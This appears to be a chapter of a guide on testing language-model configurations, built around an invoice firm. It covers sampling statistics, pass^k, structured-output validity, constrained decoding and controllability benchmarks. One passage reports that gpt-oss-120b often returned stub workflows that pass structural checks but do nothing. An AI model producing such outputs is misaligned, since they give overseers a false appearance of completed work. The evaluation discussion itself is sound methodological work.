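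The study was small, the sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants used a task the researchers had supplied. Some of the drift may have come from people getting to know an unfamiliar task, so an experienced head of accounts might change their mind less often, but it would still happen. Suppose that after 40 records the clerks reach an invoice from which the supplier has deducted a deposit. The model has recorded the full price, and the acceptance standard doesn't specify whether "total" means the full price or the amount still due. The firm adds a sentence to the standard defining "total" and grades the first 40 records again.

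It would be a mistake to raise the €500 limit for blank purchase-order numbers to €2,000 just because the model often leaves the field blank. To the person grading, this can feel like a justified revision of the criteria. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the head of accounts would let a new clerk leave the field blank for amounts up to €2,000.

Questioning people beforehand, as in *τ^τ-Bench*, can prevent some of this drift. The firm can learn about the haulier's bold figure by asking the clerk who knows about it, but nobody may think of the deposit until they see it in a record. The firm therefore needs both the interviews and a round of grading. It then finalizes the wording of the standard and opens the held-back set. If those outputs reveal another gap, the firm can amend the standard again, but it should draw new invoices for the final test. With 2,000 arriving every month,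 this takes little more than the time to check them.

### How many invoices to test

A test on a sample leaves uncertainty about the true rate, and the Wilson interval is a good way to express it. For a success rate *p* on *n* cases, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 90 successes in 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A configuration with that result could be clearly worse than the clerks or about as good.

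With 300 invoices, 285 acceptable records would be exactly 95%, but the interval would run from 92% to 97%. If the firm wants the whole interval above 95%, it needs 293 acceptable records. A configuration only slightly better than the clerks will usually fail this test. The firm can test more invoices to narrow the interval or accept more risk of a wrong choice.

Gates need even larger samples. If a failure never occurs in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With no failures in 300 invoices, the rate could still be near 1%, or 20 of the firm's invoices a month. The firm would need about 3,000 invoices without a failure, or six weeks' worth, to lower that limit to 0.1%. It could collect them by running the model alongside the clerks before relying on it. A gate of zero failures also rejects some good systems. A configuration that gets one total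 in 500 wrong has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 300 invoices. It makes sense to apply the gate to errors that get past the firm's other checks, such as a program that compares the recorded total with the sum of the net amount and the tax.

These formulas treat the invoices as independent, but a model that misreads a supplier's layout will probably misread all of that supplier's invoices. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of invoices per supplier and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With five invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.2, 300 invoices provide only as much information as 167 independent ones. A test set of a given size is therefore more informative if it covers more suppliers, with fewer invoices from each.

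### How many times to repeat each one

The same configuration can give different records for the same invoice, so one success doesn't guarantee the next. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents by Yao and colleagues, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed. If every task has a 90% chance of success each time, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

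The average can also be 90% if half the tasks never fail and the other half succeed 80% of the time. In that case, pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. The invoice firm processes each invoice once, so it would have about 200 failures a month with either pattern. But this second pattern is more useful to the firm because all the failures are in half of the invoices. If that half is the scanned invoices, clerks can check only those.

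Evaluators estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times, counting the successes *c* and averaging this ratio over all tasks:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes a task with 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* goes too far in interpreting this as the chance that eight users in a row will all be satisfied. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimator is right on average over many tasks or repeated experiments, but its estimate for one task from ten runs is unreliable.

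Results from 2026 show how much a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. E-Bench, from Tencent and two Chinese universities, has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. 数字生命卡兹克 reports that the best model, Kimi K3, succeeded in 73.8% of runs but completed only 58.8% of the tasks in all three attempts. The second figure would have been about 40% (0.738³) if every task had been equally hard, so Kimi K3's failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

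Average scores can also rank models in the wrong order for a buyer who needs consistency. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same average score (81.8 and 81.7) but pass^3 scores of 68.9 and 74.5. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Their measure of consistency gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time, whereas pass^k counts only successes.

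Repeat runs cost money that the firm could spend on testing more invoices, which would give a more precise estimate of the average success rate. At a rate of 90%, 300 different invoices give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. With 100 invoices run three times each, the standard error is between 1.7 and 3 points, and it is largest when the same invoices fail every time. The firm therefore runs its full test set once and repeats only 50 randomly chosen invoices, eight times each. It can then sort those 50 into cases that succeed every time, sometimes or never, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. Invoices that never succeed can go straight to a clerk. Those that sometimes succeed are harder to deal with, because a success in the test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

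### The invoice firm's test plan

The plan below combines these decisions. Unless a row gives another sample, the firm uses the 300 random invoices from the held-back set.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Gate or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper approval | Invoices sent to someone without authority, including the 100 awkward cases | None | Gate on the configuration |
| Right supplier and amount | Wrong supplier numbers or totals that get past the firm's other checks | None | Gate on the configuration |
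| Data protection | Servers that receive invoice data | Only those that contracts allow | Gate on the configuration |
| Valid form | Records that load into a copy of the accounting software | At least 98% | Gate on each record |
| Acceptable records | Records that meet the written standard | At least 293 of 300 | Score |
| Awkward cases | Acceptable records among the 100 awkward cases | At least 80 | Score |
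| Consistency | Invoices with acceptable records in all eight runs | At least 45 of 50 | Score |
| Control over rules | Records before and after a change to the approval limit | All affected invoices rerouted, with no more other changes than in an unedited rerun | Score |
| Clerks' time | Minutes per invoice, including checks and corrections | Under 2, compared with 3 now | Score |

A record that doesn't load also counts as unacceptable, so a configuration that reaches 293 can have at most seven failures of any kind among the 300 records. That makes the 98% threshold for valid form nearly redundant, but the firm keeps it as a separate row because formatting faults and misread invoices usually need different fixes. The firm should check valid form first, so that a clerk doesn't spend an hour grading a configuration that fails it.

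## Testing structural validity

The firm should note which structural check an invoice record fails, because a missing bracket and a non-existent supplier need different repairs.

### Levels of validity

The firm's configuration returns each record as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A record is parseable if a standard program can read it as JSON. It matches the schema if it has the required fields and each holds the right kind of value. Its references exist if the firm's files contain the supplier and purchase order it names. Finally, the accounting software has to import the record, and the software may apply rules that are not in the schema.

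IBM's study of AI-written workflows, *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, combines similar levels in one measure. A workflow counts as a structural success only if it matches the platform's schema, uses action blocks that exist, passes them values of the right type and displays correctly in the editor.

Here are five invented attempts at the paper merchant's €5,040.00 invoice, including the two faulty outputs from the earlier example (attempts 2 and 5).

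| Attempt | What is wrong with the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The closing bracket is missing | It doesn't parse |
| 2 | The total is the text "€ 5.040,00" | It fails the schema, which requires a number |
| 3 | The supplier number is 20481 instead of 20418 | The firm has no such supplier |
| 4 | The date is 2026-03-11 instead of 2026-11-03 | The import fails because the March accounts are closed |
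| 5 | The total is 4200.00 and the approver is a department head | It loads without error |

The fifth record passes the structural checks, but its content is wrong. The third and fourth records also have wrong content, and the checks caught them partly by luck. If 20481 had belonged to another supplier, the record would have passed.

The firm's check of the total against the net amount and the tax would catch the fifth record, as long as the schema also requires those two figures. A rule that the approver must be authorized to approve the recorded total would not catch it, because a department head may approve €4,200.

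### Ways to enforce the form

The simplest way to get a particular output format is to describe it in the prompt, but models don't always comply. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on four output formats. With prompting alone, only 55.7% of outputs had the right form.

Constrained decoding raised the figure to 92.2%. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. In constrained decoding, a program first masks every token that would break the required format, which means setting its probability to zero, and scales up the rest:

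*p*′(token) = *p*(token) ÷ *Z* for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

*Z* is the combined probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has reached the total field and gives 50% to a euro sign, 40% to 5040 and 10% to 4200. The mask removes the euro sign, so *Z* is 0.5 and the two numbers rise to 80% and 20%. The total will now be a number, but 5040, the right amount, is still only four times as likely as 4200.

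Lee and colleagues call this method myopic because the program checks whether the next token is legal, but not where it leads. Suppose that, without a mask, the model would write the total in the European style, 5.040,00, 60% of the time and as 5040.00 otherwise. The mask allows 5.040, a valid JSON number, and the comma, which separates fields. It then blocks the two zeros because the next field's name must start there, so the model moves on to the approver field. The finished record is valid but gives the total as 5.04 euros. Without the mask, the European-style total would have made the record fail to parse, and someone would have noticed.

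More elaborate methods try to give each complete valid output the share it would have if the model's invalid outputs were thrown away:

*p*\*(output) = *p*(output) ÷ (combined probability of all valid outputs)

Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it. When valid outputs are common, a developer can get the same result by discarding each invalid output and starting again. In the example, every record the developer keeps would have the right total.

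Validate-and-retry works on this principle. A program checks the finished output and, if it fails, asks the model again, usually including the error message, up to a set number of attempts. If attempts are independent, three tries at the paper merchant's invoice would give the right total 78% of the time, and a clerk would handle the other 22% (0.6³). The mask would give the right total 40% of the time and a silent error the other 60%. In practice, a developer would first tell the model which number format to use, which would improve the results of both methods.

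JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, an article about a company that sells constrained-decoding software, objects that retries multiply costs, add delay and may never succeed. Retries fail most clearly when the same fault recurs. In a small test of 25 cases per library, Shapiro and colleagues compared software libraries with and without retries. Three libraries had invalid outputs in 20% to 40% of cases, and retries raised validity for none of them. The average number of calls per case rose from 1 to 1.6 for two of these libraries and to 2.2 for the third, which is consistent with every failing case using four calls and still failing.

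IBM's system is designed to reduce the work and risk involved in retries. A program lists the errors by line and repairs simple ones itself. For the rest, the model writes a patch that changes only the faulty parts, with a default limit of two rounds. Even with these repairs, structural success ranged from only 31.5% to 82.8% across six models when each had to write the whole workflow in one call. IBM then had the models write the variables, the main blocks and the nested blocks in separate steps, and success rose to between 74.1% and 97.8%. The new version also planned earlier and gave the models more reference material, so the separate steps may not account for the whole gain. A six-field invoice record is probably too simple to need separate steps.

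Many developers leave constrained decoding to the model's provider by sending a schema with the prompt, which the provider's schema mode then applies. The older "JSON mode" is weaker because it is meant only to produce valid JSON (Tam, Wu and colleagues, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, 2024), so a record can parse and still lack a field.

Schema modes do not fully guarantee valid records either. A reply that reaches its length limit can break off mid-record, and two decoding engines can interpret the same schema differently. In an example from .txt, the company in the case study, one engine allows a slash after "2026" in a date field and another does not. The first could produce "2026/05/26", which is not a valid date under the JSON Schema standard. The firm should therefore check every record with its own validator, whichever method it uses.

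A strict schema can also force a model to make something up. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence*, a software vendor's post, describes a receipt-reading program that is given a photo of an elephant. If the schema allows only receipts, the model cannot report the mistake. The invoice firm's suppliers sometimes send payment reminders, and a model that has to return an invoice record might turn a reminder into a second invoice for the same goods. The schema should include a "not an invoice" record with a field for the reason, and the firm should count those records separately.

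### How often valid outputs are wrong

In their main experiment, from November 2026, Shapiro and colleagues ran each of 300 inputs three times through each of six Python implementations, for a total of 5,400 runs. Five implementations used libraries that connect models to other software, and the sixth used only the provider's software development kit (SDK). All six ran gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Their program rechecked every output against the schema, regardless of what the library had reported.

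Overall, 68.4% of the outputs (3,691) were valid. The program then scored each one between 0 and 1 against a known answer and flagged the 1,290 valid outputs (35%) that scored below 0.99.

| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
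| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

People have not yet reviewed the flagged outputs, so the flags are not confirmed errors. The threshold is strict enough to flag an extraction record with one wrong field out of six, which scores 0.83 because the score averages over fields. Assuming invalid outputs scored zero, the flagged extraction records averaged about 0.84, so most of their fields were right. But one wrong field still matters to a firm if that field is the total. The low flag rate for summaries may partly reflect a more lenient scorer, which looks for facts from the source and penalises unsupported content.

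The libraries differed widely in how often they produced valid outputs. PydanticAI and LangGraph did so every time and DSPy 99.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for both Agno and the plain SDK and 32.8% for CrewAI.

The plain SDK produced valid outputs exactly 33.3% of the time on three tasks: extraction (100 of 300), database queries (50 of 150) and request routing (50 of 150). Each input ran three times, so if the SDK had always handled some inputs and never handled others, the number of valid outputs would be a multiple of three, which neither 100 nor 50 is. The simplest explanation is that every input succeeded in one of its three runs and failed in the other two.

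Other results in the paper support this reading. In the 25-case test of retries, the plain SDK gave valid outputs 100% of the time with a single call each, while DSPy fell to 80%. In the main experiment, the SDK's valid outputs were as good as PydanticAI's, with both averaging an extraction score of about 0.92. Agno had almost the same validity rates as the SDK on every task, and so did CrewAI except on request routing, where it never gave a valid output. These similar rates suggest a shared technical fault during two of the repeats, such as failed connections or an incompatible software version. Shapiro and colleagues count failed calls in the total, so an outage would lower the validity rate even if the model had made no errors.

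The paper doesn't explain the 33.3%, and its public code repository leaves out the raw results by default. Until someone finds the cause, the study is not a good reason to choose one library over another. The finding that outputs can be valid but wrong is more reliable. The three libraries with almost perfect validity averaged only 0.89 to 0.92 on extraction.

IBM's study, from August 2026, shows a much larger gap between form and content. IBM collected 29 IT automation requests from real use, such as finding and closing network access on certain ports. Six models handled each request eight times in each of the system's two versions, for 2,784 runs. A seventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded three valid workflows for each combination of request, model and version. A request counted as satisfied if at least two of the three workflows passed.

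In the new version, gpt-oss-120b had the highest structural success rate, 97.8%, but satisfied only two of the 29 requests (6.9%). It often returned a "stub", a workflow with just one block, a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable. Stubs match the schema and display correctly, but they do nothing. In the old version, the model had a structural success rate of 82.8% and satisfied 24.1% of requests, so a team that tracked only structural success would have seen an improvement.

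Llama 4 Maverick did best at 55.2%, but with only 29 requests, the 95% interval is about 38% to 72%. The figure also excludes Llama's invalid outputs, which were nearly one in ten, and nobody has yet checked the grading model's grades against human ones. Still, the gap between 97.8% and 6.9% is too large for small grading errors to explain.

If the necessary action really is missing, a stub can be more useful than a plausible workflow that does the wrong thing, but counting it as a success is harmful. IBM could require at least one working action in every workflow and give the model a separate way to decline, as the invoice firm does with payment reminders.

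### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

In 2024, Tam and colleagues raised the concern that enforcing a format could make a model's answers worse. They compared free text with structured formats on three reasoning tasks, and JSON mode usually scored lowest. In one task, which was to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it committed to an answer before doing any reasoning. Scores on classification tasks often held steady or improved with structured formats, probably because the format limited the model to the permitted answers.

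Tam and colleagues later tested gpt-4o-mini with a proper schema mode, and the losses shrank. On school mathematics problems, it scored 94.6% in free text, 91.7% in schema mode and 87.0% in JSON mode. On the letter task, schema mode was slightly ahead of free text.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair. Kurt has a commercial interest because he works for .txt, but the objection is easy to check. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or name any fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt and reran the three tasks on one of the original models, Llama 3 8B. Structured output scored 1 to 4 points higher, a small lead given that the letter test has only 150 questions.

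Kurt also showed how much a score can depend on the program that reads the answers. Tam and colleagues had used a second model to find the final answer in each reply. On one set of saved replies to the letter task, this method gave 57% accuracy. A strict search pattern gave 35% because it missed answers such as "e-S-S-E", and a more flexible pattern gave 61%.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask. The six open-weight models they tested averaged 61.5% on reasoning tasks in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the mask was also on. Most of the loss came from the request. Three recent commercial models showed no average loss from the request alone.

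The mask did cause trouble in one of those three. With a mask for XML, another structured format, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its developer trained it mainly for that format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask alone can't make a correct, valid output less likely if the prompt stays the same. At each step, the mask divides the probability of an allowed token by *Z*, which is at most 1. Over a whole output of *T* tokens,

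*p*′(output) = *p*(output) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

so the probability of every valid output stays the same or rises. In their experiments on the letter task, models first reasoned in free text and then wrote the answer separately. Masking that answer raised accuracy by 1 to 6 points. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that points the same way and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

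But the proof applies equally to valid outputs that are wrong. In the invoice example, the mask left the chance of 5040.00 at 40%, which is consistent with the proof, and raised the chance of 5.04 from almost nothing to 60%. The proof also compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, so it doesn't show that masking is better than validate-and-retry.

Many of the gains in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments came from including information about the answer in the mask, such as a requirement that it have exactly four letters. The invoice firm could similarly allow only supplier numbers in its files. This would rule out 20481, but it would also force the model to give an invoice from a new supplier an existing supplier's number, so the list of allowed values needs an entry for "unknown".

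*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that enforcing a schema caused large losses in accuracy in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main test, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. Part of the loss comes from the way Ray counted, because the 19.7% includes correct answers in outputs that software couldn't have used. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, which could be due to chance.

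Ray's second test is harder to explain away. A model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether or not Ray enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when he did. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. One 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, which a calendar would have accepted.

If the prompt was the same and unmasked outputs were already valid, the mask had almost nothing to remove, and the proof implies almost no change. Something else probably differed. The decoding engine may have required a field order or spacing style that the validator didn't, which would push the model away from the form it would otherwise tend to produce. Ray didn't isolate the cause, but found that another small model's accuracy depended on which engine ran it.

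JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark by Geng and colleagues, evaluates constrained-decoding engines. According to Shapiro and colleagues, it is one of several benchmarks that separate schema adherence from the correctness of the values. Nguyen and colleagues cite it for the finding that masking takes more computation as constraints become more complex. Shapiro and colleagues also cite evidence that validate-and-retry can handle more real-world schemas than some constrained-decoding systems.

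Researchers on both sides agree that the remedy is to let the model reason before the constraint begins. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering in free text and converting the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. This method roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that uses fewer tokens: within a single call, the model reasons freely until a trigger token turns the mask on. A developer limited to one JSON record can at least put a reasoning field before the answer.

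The invoice firm mostly needs a model to copy values, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction. But Ray's calendar task was also mostly copying, so the firm should check for losses on its own invoices. It can run the 100 invoices in its working set with schema mode on and off, keeping the prompt and validator the same.

Suppose that 91 of 100 records are valid without schema mode and 89 of those are acceptable, while with schema mode all 100 are valid and 93 are acceptable. Schema mode produces more acceptable records, but it also raises the number of valid but wrong records from two to seven. If those records all have a wrong supplier number, at €150 each, errors cost €1,050 with schema mode. Without it, they cost €318, including €2 for each of the nine invoices that a clerk has to type in. The firm would do better to leave schema mode off and retry the nine failures.

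### What to record for each run

With fuller records, anyone could see whether the plain SDK really failed in two complete repeats. Ray recommends recording much more than a pass or a fail, as do Shapiro and colleagues, and the invoice firm can adapt their lists of what to record.

| What to keep | What it helps the firm find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, schema, library and decoding engine, with all settings | Whether two runs tested the same configuration |
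| Invoice, supplier, repeat number and time | Whether failures cluster in one layout or one repeat |
| Every call and error message, including calls that returned nothing | Whether the model or the connection failed, and what retries cost |
| The raw text of each attempt, before any repair | What the model wrote and what other software fixed |
| The library's own report and the firm's validation result | Whether the library accepts records that the firm would reject |
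| The first level at which the record failed | Which part to repair |
| The grade against the acceptance standard | Which valid records are wrong |
| Time taken and tokens used | Whether the method is fast and cheap enough |

The raw text contains suppliers' details, so the firm should protect it as carefully as the invoices themselves.

The firm should report validity on the first attempt separately from validity after retries, and divide both by the number of invoices it sent, including those whose calls failed. Suppose 285 of the 300 random invoices give valid records on the first attempt, 11 more do after a retry, and four never do. Validity is then 95% on the first attempt and 98.7% after retries, which meets the 98% threshold. If 293 of the 296 valid records are acceptable, the configuration meets that threshold too. The firm still has to look at the other three, because if one has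 a wrong supplier number that no other check caught, the configuration fails a gate and the firm can't use it as it is.

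## Testing controllability

A configuration can produce correct, valid records and still be hard to change. The invoice firm will want to change it often, because approval limits rise, departments merge and auditors ask for new fields. The firm therefore needs to know whether outputs obey a stated constraint and show the requested degree of a property, whether everything else stays the same, and whether an ordinary user can get the result in a few attempts. Each of these needs its own measure, because a configuration can do well on one and badly on another.

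| What to test | Measure | Example from the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Share of instructions met, and share of outputs that meet all their instructions | Totals appear without a euro sign |
| Degree | Gap between the requested and the actual change, as a share of the requested change | Routing switches at exactly €6,000 |
| Side effects | Unrequested changes, compared with those in an unedited rerun | Purchase-order numbers stay in place |
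| Reachability | Share of users who get an acceptable result within a set number of attempts | A clerk can change the rule without a developer |

### Obeying stated constraints

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply as it stands. Under loose scoring, it also checks versions with the bold markers, first line or last line removed, and passes the reply if any version passes. Loose scoring avoids failing a reply for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that is too long. The invoice firm needs strict scoring because its accounting software doesn't remove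 greetings.

GPT-4 met 83.57% of the instructions under strict scoring, but it met all the instructions in only 76.89% of the prompts. The gap grows with the number of instructions per prompt. If failures are independent, a model that meets each of ten instructions 95% of the time meets all ten in about 60% of outputs (0.95¹⁰). But failures may not be independent. If they all fell in the same outputs, 95% of outputs would meet all ten instructions, and if no output had more than one failure, only 50% would. Evaluators should report both shares because neither can be calculated from the other.

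IFEval soon became too easy. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B at 0.950. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of instruction rather than the general skill of following instructions. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* at 83.3%. Some of that rise may again come from practice on this style of constraint, because Pyatkin and colleagues also published 29 constraints for training and showed that such training raises the score.

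The constraints in both benchmarks are mostly separate from the content. In real work, the two often affect each other, as when a summary has to cover five points in 100 words. *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 174 cases: 64 writing tasks with two to six interwoven constraints, 70 workflows with branches and tool calls, and 40 tasks from the logs of a medical service.

On the writing tasks, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro met almost the same share of constraints, 75.5% and 75.8%, but o3-mini met every constraint in 16.6% of its outputs and Gemini in only 6.4%. With 64 tasks, that difference could be due to chance, but both figures are low. If a task had four constraints and failures were independent, about a third of outputs would meet them all, so the failures must be spread more evenly across outputs. Constraints on format and structure, which include word limits, are the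 most likely cause. Gemini met 62% of these and at least 88% of each other kind.

Gemini did better on the medical tasks, where it met 81.7% of the constraints overall and satisfied every constraint in 41.5% of cases. In one example, it added extra content despite a rule against doing so. On the workflows, it got 84.4% of the steps right but completed only 70% of the tasks. Xue and colleagues tested no model newer than 2025, so current models may well score higher.

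The best evidence for current models comes from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 784 document-writing tasks. In most groups of tasks, each constraint applies to one section. For example, a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships might need its history section in German. In the other groups, every constraint applies to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when constraints applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole document. Kimi K3 had the highest average on whole-document tasks, at 0.84. These scores are weighted shares of the constraints met, so the share of perfect documents would be lower.

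The benchmark may account for some of the lost points. A language model graded many of the constraints, and its agreement with human graders was moderate (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also did not check whether each task's constraints contradicted one another, and contradictions are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text. Still, the invoice firm has some reason to write a separate instruction for each field, such as "the total has no currency symbol", instead of one rule for the whole record.

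### More specific requests

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests how control changes as a request becomes more specific. It covers three domains (language features, sentiment and personality), each at three levels of specificity. In one example, the first-level target is more redundant text, the second is restating a point immediately in other words, and the third is including the characters "(i.e.,". Each level in each domain has eight targets, with 30 test questions per target.

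Another model, gpt-4.1-mini, scored every reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target (*C*), followed the question's instructions (*I*) and read as fluent text (*F*). Xu and colleagues combined the three scores in a harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

A single low score pulls this average down more than it would an ordinary average. A fluent, helpful reply that mostly misses the target, with scores of 4, 4 and 1, gets 2.0 instead of 3.0.

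They compared prompting with activation steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a "direction" to the model's internal values as it runs. A direction is a list of numbers associated with the target. DiffMean estimates it from existing activations, while RePS trains it on examples. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores, averaged over the three domains in the paper's detailed results.

| Method | Level 1 (what to express) | Level 2 (how to express it) | Level 3 (exact wording) |
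|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Activation steering matched prompting at the first level, but its control weakened as the requests became more specific. At the third level, steering with DiffMean did no better than no steering. Prompting held steady, probably because a prompt can specify exact words, while a steering direction only pushes the text toward a general quality. Stronger steering tended to raise the target score, but beyond a certain point replies became less fluent and followed the question less closely.

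The invoice firm steers its model with a prompt, so it doesn't need to expect this collapse. The finding would matter more if a vendor offered a "formality" slider that worked by changing the model's activations. Xu and colleagues tested three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only one target at a time.

### Missed targets and side effects

A program can tell whether a reply has fewer than 100 words, but many requests are matters of degree, such as making a letter slightly more formal. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both how far a rewrite misses such a target and what else it changes. They describe each text by its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all on scales from 0 to 1. The original text, the requested text and the model's output then become three points in the same space.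 The distance from the output to the requested point is the steering error, which has two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ requested movement

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction ÷ actual movement

Suppose the invoice firm wants to lower the reading difficulty of a notice to suppliers from 0.7 to 0.3 and keep its formality at 0.6. The model's version has a difficulty of 0.4 and a formality of 0.3, so it is nearly as simple as the firm wanted but much too casual. Difficulty fell by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 25% (0.1/0.4). The unrequested change in formality was 0.3 out of a total change of 0.42 (√(0.3² + 0.3²)), so orthogonality is 0.71 (0.3/0.42).

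Side effects like that one were typical in Chang and colleagues' tests. They gave each model 32 rewriting goals for each of 64 texts, or 2,048 in total. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guesses, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. At that level, a text moves about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested degree but had nearly as many side effects. Llama also did worse when a request went against a common pairing, such as asking for text that is harder to read but less formal (0.535), than when it followed one (0.404).

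Telling a model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the best one helped, but it took a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on requests about difficulty and formality. Its average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, almost entirely because its output came closer to the requested degree. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

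The untrained model scored low on orthogonality, which measures unwanted changes, partly because it copied the original text unchanged in 13.2% of cases. When the researchers rewarded only low orthogonality, that measure dropped to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463. Evaluators who measure side effects therefore also need to measure whether the model made the intended changes.

The rewriting goals included combinations that few users would request, and the results were measured with formulas, such as one that calculated formality from the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The size of these side effects is therefore weak evidence of how an edit to an invoice prompt will turn out, but the method is well suited to testing such an edit.

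Several papers extend the search for side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) adds checks on closely related behaviour. For example, if developers make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, they should confirm that it still refuses dangerous ones, including when someone tries to trick it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) runs the steered and unsteered model on the same prompts and compares their language quality, general abilities and safety. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped the effects of steering on 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often one-way, so changing one behaviour could shift a second even if changing the second did not affect the first. Ong and colleagues could largely predict these effects from the unsteered model, which would let developers check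 for likely problems before making a change.

### Outputs that users can reach

A model may be able to produce exactly what a user wants without the user ever finding the words that would get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split a user's disappointment into two gaps:

best possible output − output the user gets = (best possible output − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − output the user gets)

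The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, Vafa and colleagues had a model generate an image, showed it to a person and gave them five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. The model could clearly produce the image because it had already done so. Other people judged how close the attempts came.

The study covered ten image models, 277 participants and 554 target images. Judges found the reproductions unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Much of the improvement seemed to come from simply trying again. When a language model reworded people's first prompts without seeing the target, its best result achieved 52% of the improvement that people made in the same number of attempts.

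Poor descriptions explained only part of the problem. For 54% of first prompts, judges thought the prompt matched the target better than it matched the image the model made from it. In a second experiment, participants did better when they chose between suggested variations instead of rewriting their prompts. When a trained system made the suggestions, the last image was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when participants rewrote their prompts.

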